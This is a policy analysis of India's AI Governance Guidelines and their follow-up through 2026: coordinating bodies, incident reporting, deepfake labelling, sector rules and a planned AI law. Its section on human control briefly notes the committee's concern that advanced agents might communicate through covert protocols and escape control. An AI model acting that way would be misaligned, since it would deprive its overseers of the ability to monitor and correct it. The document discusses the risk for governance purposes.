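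IFF argued more broadly that such systems contain assumptions about authority and control, and warned that combining them with public infrastructure such as Aadhaar, the national digital identity system, could deepen surveillance and exclusion unless the law protects people's rights. The committee, by contrast, sees public infrastructure as a way to offer privacy and accountability to very large numbers of users at low cost. Both could be right about different systems, since a tool that records consent can protect people only if they are free to refuse it.

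### Human control and the word "mandate"

The committee treats loss of control over AI as a separate category of risk. It is concerned about autonomous agents, including the possibility that advanced systems might communicate through covert protocols. Where appropriate, it wants people to be able to review or override a system's outputs at critical decision points, before harm occurs. For uses where human review is too slow, such as high-speed trading, it suggests circuit breakers and automatic limits. Critical sectors would also need regular testing, monitoring and audit trails.

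These are reasonable engineering practices, but the committee does not define a critical decision point. Its glossary describes keeping a "human in the loop" as a way to improve a system's performance and reliability, and does not mention a power to stop the system.

Some of the recommendations use strong verbs for a non-binding text. One is to "mandate" grievance redressal mechanisms, and another is to "require" human oversight, especially in sensitive sectors involving critical infrastructure. The committee has no power to impose these duties, so the recommendations are best read as advice to the government and regulators to do so. The Press Information Bureau's February 2026 explainer on the Guidelines used "mandating" for both, but still listed them as recommendations.

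The committee wants complaint channels to be visible, multilingual and reasonably quick, but until someone acts on this advice, companies can decide for themselves how to handle complaints. Malhotra objected that the committee does not specify the process or the remedies. A rejected job applicant might therefore get a prompt reply in a language they understand but have no way to overturn the decision.

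### Rights and the government's own use of AI

IFF's other main criticism was that the committee treats unfair AI as a failure of ethics or policy rather than a possible violation of constitutional rights. This distinction matters most when the government uses AI, because constitutional rights bind the state directly. IFF wanted stricter duties for public bodies than for companies. It noted that the Guidelines require no public register of the algorithms used in welfare or policing, and give people no right to a human alternative for essential services. The committee described New Zealand's charter for government algorithms in its survey of other countries but did not propose an Indian equivalent.

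In December, Prasada defended the government's approach in general terms. Prasada told parliament that the government combines legal and technical safeguards so that innovation does not compromise citizens' safety, trust or rights, and that it funds research on deepfake detection and privacy protection. This answer did not address IFF's specific proposals for the public sector. In February 2026, IFF and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate published a joint report, *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding*. The two groups warned about the consequences of gaps in AI governance for the media, free speech and privacy, according to Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India’s AI governance* (2026).

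## Which proposals have been carried out, and does India now plan an AI law?

The government has created the two coordinating bodies that the drafting committee proposed, but with a different membership and a wider mandate than the committee suggested. It has also made labels compulsory on realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. The rest of the committee's action plan shows much less sign of progress. During 2026 the government dropped its position that India did not need a separate AI law. It promised a consultation paper by early November, but had not published it by 6 December.

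### The coordinating bodies

The Guidelines divided the work among three bodies. The AI Governance Group (AIGG), a small permanent group of ministries and regulators chaired by the PSA, would set AI policy and coordinate it across government. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) would brief the AIGG on new capabilities, risks and foreign developments. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the IndiaAI Mission had recently established, would test systems, draft standards and advise government and industry. Sector regulators would keep their enforcement powers.

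On 13 April 2026 MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) in place of the AIGG. The order, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), lists ten members. This list differs considerably from the committee's own, which the committee had called illustrative.

| | Proposed AIGG | AIGEG |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | PSA | Ashwini Vaishnaw, minister for electronics and IT |
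| Vice-chair | None | Jitin Prasada, junior minister at MeitY |
| Ministries and departments | MeitY, home affairs, external affairs, science and technology, telecommunications | MeitY, science and technology, telecommunications, economic affairs |
| Advisers | NITI Aayog, the PSA's office | NITI Aayog, the PSA, the chief economic adviser, the National Security Council Secretariat |
| Regulators | Telecoms, competition and data protection, plus sector bodies such as those for banking, securities and medical research | None |

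A cabinet minister has more authority than a scientific adviser to settle disputes between ministries. But Vaishnaw also runs the ministry responsible for promoting AI, so the AIGEG is less independent of that ministry than a group under the PSA would have been.

Leaving out the regulators is a bigger change. The Guidelines rely on regulators to enforce existing law, and the AIGEG's first task is to coordinate policy across ministries, departments and regulators. Nadkarni reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, that their exclusion raised questions about how comprehensive the arrangement was. One possible defence is that a central bank or competition authority should not take direction from a group led by a minister. The AIGEG could still consult the regulators, but they have no part in its decisions.

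MeitY took six of the AIGEG's nine terms of reference almost word for word from the Guidelines. The other three concern the economy and jobs. The AIGEG must work with industry on a ten-year roadmap for deploying AI that identifies the jobs and regions AI will affect. It must also assess effects on the labour market in advance and plan for them, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", depending on whether the data, skills, laws and capacity for labour adjustment are ready. The government's annual Economic Survey had called for a body that could align AI deployment with "labour realities", according to Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* (2026).

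The "defer" category goes beyond anything in the Guidelines because it lets the group recommend holding back a use of AI because of job losses. This is in some tension with the sutra that puts innovation before restraint. The labour ministry, which would presumably have to help displaced workers, is not a member of the group.

MeitY set up the TPEC on the same day, in *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026). It has six members:

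- the secretary of MeitY, S. Krishnan, as chair
- Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras
- Rajat Moona, director of IIT Gandhinagar
- a representative of Nasscom
- a representative of the Data Security Council of India, an industry body that Nasscom founded
- a representative of the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology

Ravindran is the only named member who sat on the drafting committee. The order does not name the three industry representatives.

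MeitY described the TPEC as a carefully selected group from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). The drafting committee had also wanted experts in law, public administration and national security. Krishnan has experience in administration, but the order reserves no seat for a lawyer, a security specialist or civil society. Industry associations hold half the seats. The Centre for Internet & Society had feared something close to this in 2025, when it asked MeitY to cap industry's share of the proposed secretariat. Krishnan leads the TPEC and is also the convener of the AIGEG, which the TPEC advises.

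The AISI needed money and staff more than a founding order. The committee asked the government to resource it adequately and suggested a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a central office works with outside institutions. In late July 2026, according to a later column by Nadkarni, the government reported that the IndiaAI Mission was supporting 13 responsible-AI projects on subjects such as bias, explainability, privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment. The projects match the committee's short-term aim of putting safety tools into use, but they are research grants and do not show whether the AISI has begun testing commercial models or issuing draft standards.

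### The incident database

The committee kept the January draft's proposal for an AI incident database to which organisations could report confidentially and without penalty. In the committee's version, a central system would query smaller databases that share a common format and are run by regulators or other authorised bodies.

The Guidelines are inconsistent about what would count as an incident. The main text gives the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm, while the glossary includes malfunctions "potentially causing harm". If a hospital's diagnostic system missed a tumour but a doctor noticed in time, the hospital would have an incident to report under the glossary's definition but probably not under the OECD's.

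In *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, a discussion paper from Ravindran's centre, Raju and Ravindran (2025) proposed a fuller and stricter design. Theirs also has a central database linked to local ones, but with an independent ombudsman in charge. They argued that India had no agency for AI incidents comparable to CERT-In. The committee preferred to use CERT-In's existing reporting system for weaknesses in critical sectors.

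Raju and Ravindran's process has six stages: identification, reporting, assessment, publication, response and resolution. The ombudsman would set deadlines for reporting, checking and publishing incidents, and would anonymise the data. Developers and deployers of high-risk public AI systems, and organisations that use AI in their daily work, would have to report incidents. Citizens could also report them, and software would search news articles, legal documents and existing databases for unreported cases.

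Compulsory reporting addresses a weakness in the committee's version, under which companies have little reason to volunteer their failures. But Raju and Ravindran also wanted sector regulators to be able to fine those responsible or shut a system down after an incident. A company that expects a fine has a reason to describe a failure as something else. The ombudsman would not impose the penalties, but it would pass information to the regulators who do, so that separation would only partly reassure companies.

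The paper also calls for a law requiring AI providers to disclose risks and incidents, and for a "Public Sector AI Watch", a register of the AI systems that the government uses on the public in welfare, law enforcement and healthcare. The Internet Freedom Foundation criticised the Guidelines for lacking such a register. On this point, the committee's chair had co-written a proposal closer to the foundation's position than the Guidelines were.

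### The rest of the action plan

The committee sorted its proposals into short, medium and long term but gave no dates for these periods. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau listed the incident database, the risk framework and the circular on existing law as still to be done. The best later source for checking progress is AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of official measures, updated on 1 July.

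| Proposal | Timing in the Guidelines | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AIGG and TPEC | Short term | Set up in April 2026, with the AIGEG in place of the AIGG |
| India-specific framework for assessing and classifying risk | Short term | Not among the MeitY measures that AZB & Partners list |
| Master circular on the laws that apply to AI | Short term | Not listed |
| Groundwork for the incident database | Short term | Raju and Ravindran's design exists; no official step listed |
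| Working incident database | Medium term | Not listed |
| Schedule for compliance with accountability measures | "in the next 9-12 months" | Not listed |

A law firm's tracker would miss work going on inside a ministry and anything published after 1 July. This matters most for the compliance schedule. Its target of nine to twelve months from publication fell between August and November 2026, so the tracker was too early to show whether MeitY met it.

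The master circular should have been among the easier items, because it would explain existing laws rather than create new ones. It also matters to the committee's argument, because if existing law already covers most AI harms, companies and the people they harm need to know which laws apply and how regulators interpret them. An employer using recruitment software, for example, has only the committee's illustrative list of Acts for guidance.

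The committee wanted the risk framework to classify risks using evidence of harm in India, which the database was supposed to supply. Without the database, officials have to rely on foreign data, press reports and court cases.

### Labelling rules

The government moved fastest on deepfakes. MeitY amended its rules for intermediaries on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. According to AZB & Partners, they apply to computer-made or computer-altered audio and visual material that looks authentic and that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. Text therefore falls outside the definition, as would an obvious cartoon.

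Services that help people create or share such material must take reasonable technical steps to block unlawful content. They must label the rest prominently and attach metadata or another identifier that points to the tool used. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic uploads before publication.

The amendment also shortened the deadlines for removing illegal content. Platforms have three hours to act on a government or court direction, and two hours for certain sensitive material, including deepfakes and intimate images shared without consent. A platform that fails to meet these duties can lose its immunity for what users post.

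These duties are binding, but they did not result from the Guidelines. MeitY published the first draft of the rules on 22 October 2025, two weeks before the Guidelines came out. The drafting committee wanted the AIGG to review content authentication and recommend measures, but the rules took effect almost two months before the AIGEG existed.

The penalty may also be weak for the companies that make the content, because they may have no immunity to lose. Losing immunity is a serious threat to a social media platform, which carries millions of other people's posts. But the drafting committee doubted that the immunity covers many systems that generate content. It wanted an amendment to settle whether such systems count as intermediaries, but the question was still open in the 2026 monsoon session. When an opposition MP, Manish Tewari, asked then whether chatbots qualify, Prasada replied that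 it depends on the service and what the system does, according to Nadkarni.

MeitY proposed further changes on 30 March and revised them on 21 April. Labels would have to stay visible for as long as the content plays. Platforms would also have to follow MeitY's written advisories, codes and guidelines as part of the due diligence on which their immunity depends. This could let MeitY make parts of the Guidelines binding on platforms without a new Act. To do so, MeitY would have to state the legal basis for each instruction and the kind of intermediary it covers.

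The draft would also extend government oversight of online news to ordinary users' posts about current affairs. The Editors Guild of India and DIGIPUB, an association of digital news publishers, demanded the draft's "unconditional withdrawal", and SFLC.in warned of "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship", as Nadkarni reported. These objections mostly concern ministerial power over speech, so someone could accept them and still support labels on deepfakes. The proposals were still a draft on 1 July.

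### Sector rules

Regulators have continued to write their own rules, as intended under the Guidelines. On 24 June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India released draft guidance on managing the risks of models. It covers AI systems and models bought from other companies, and applies to banks, other lenders and credit information companies, according to Nadkarni. In March, the competition authority advised companies to conduct voluntary audits of their own AI systems for anti-competitive effects.

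The telecom regulator followed on 30 October 2026 with a draft based on the seven sutras, the principles that a central bank committee wrote for finance. Telecom is the second regulated industry the principles have reached, though only in draft.

The strictest of these sector rules predates the Guidelines. In February 2025 the securities regulator made the firms it regulates responsible for all consequences of relying on AI outputs, whether they built the system or bought it. This is simpler than the committee's graded liability, and an investor who loses money knows whom to pursue.

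### From "not needed" to a planned law

The first sign of a change came two weeks after MeitY formed the AIGEG. On 29 April, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that senior officials expected the group to push for a unified legal framework. It would cover every company offering AI in India, including developers of language models and chatbots, and would limit what their products may do. One unnamed official argued that India had rules for internet companies but that AI posed "a different set of challenges", and wanted AI companies to be accountable under Indian law.

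In an interview with the Press Trust of India on 11 June, Vaishnaw said that India needed a new AI law because "the world of AI is very different" from the world of 2000, when parliament passed the IT Act. The drafting committee had also noted the Act's age, but concluded that the government should amend it. Nadkarni thought that the government might still include AI in its long-planned overhaul of the Act. On 9 July, Krishnan said that the ministry would start discussions with interested groups and begin drafting AI regulation. Seven months earlier, the government had still preferred to rely on existing law as far as possible.

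On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. It would form the basis for regulation and cover safety, skills and inclusion (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). He called safety the most important point and deepfakes a nuisance that leads people into "believing wrong things" (IANS, 2026, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*). The Free Press Journal (2026) also listed psychological risks among the topics, in *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month*.

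Vaishnaw kept to the techno-legal approach, saying that "AI cannot be regulated by just having a law" and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks. On 23 October, he was more definite about legislation, telling a conference in New Delhi that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that the consultation paper would now appear in the "coming weeks" and would seek the views of citizens as well as industry.

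The change only partly contradicts the committee's position, which was based on the risks it saw in 2025. The speed of the change is surprising, though, because the committee had treated new laws as a long-term option.

Cybersecurity probably contributed. In May 2026 the securities regulator warned firms about AI tools such as Mythos that find weaknesses in software, and set up a task force on them. Later that month CERT-In published advice on defending against AI-assisted attacks. The Reserve Bank gave banks until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of their exposure to such risks. This danger had received much less attention when the committee was writing. But the agencies acted under powers they already had, which gives some support to the committee's original view.

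Courts repeatedly ordered the removal of deepfakes in 2026 under existing protections for privacy, reputation and personality. In August the Bombay High Court did so for a government minister, Nitin Gadkari, and asked why platforms could not deal with clearly abusive material without a court case. Existing law can help victims who are able to sue, but most people cannot easily do that, and a statute could give them a quicker route.

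Commentators have had few details of the planned law to assess. Nadkarni, an executive at the software company Persistent Systems, thought that a central law might bring structure to a growing collection of principles, sector rules and court decisions, if it did not slow innovation. The Internet Freedom Foundation had asked from the start for enforceable rules and for strict duties on public bodies. The topics reported for the paper do not include the government's own use of AI, so a law based on them could be binding and still omit much of what the foundation wanted.

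The paper did not appear within the promised month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to these developments, and noted that it came amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. It is reasonable to take new capabilities into account before asking for comments. But advanced models will keep changing, and a consultation paper is only the first step, so MeitY will at some point have to publish proposals that it expects to revise.
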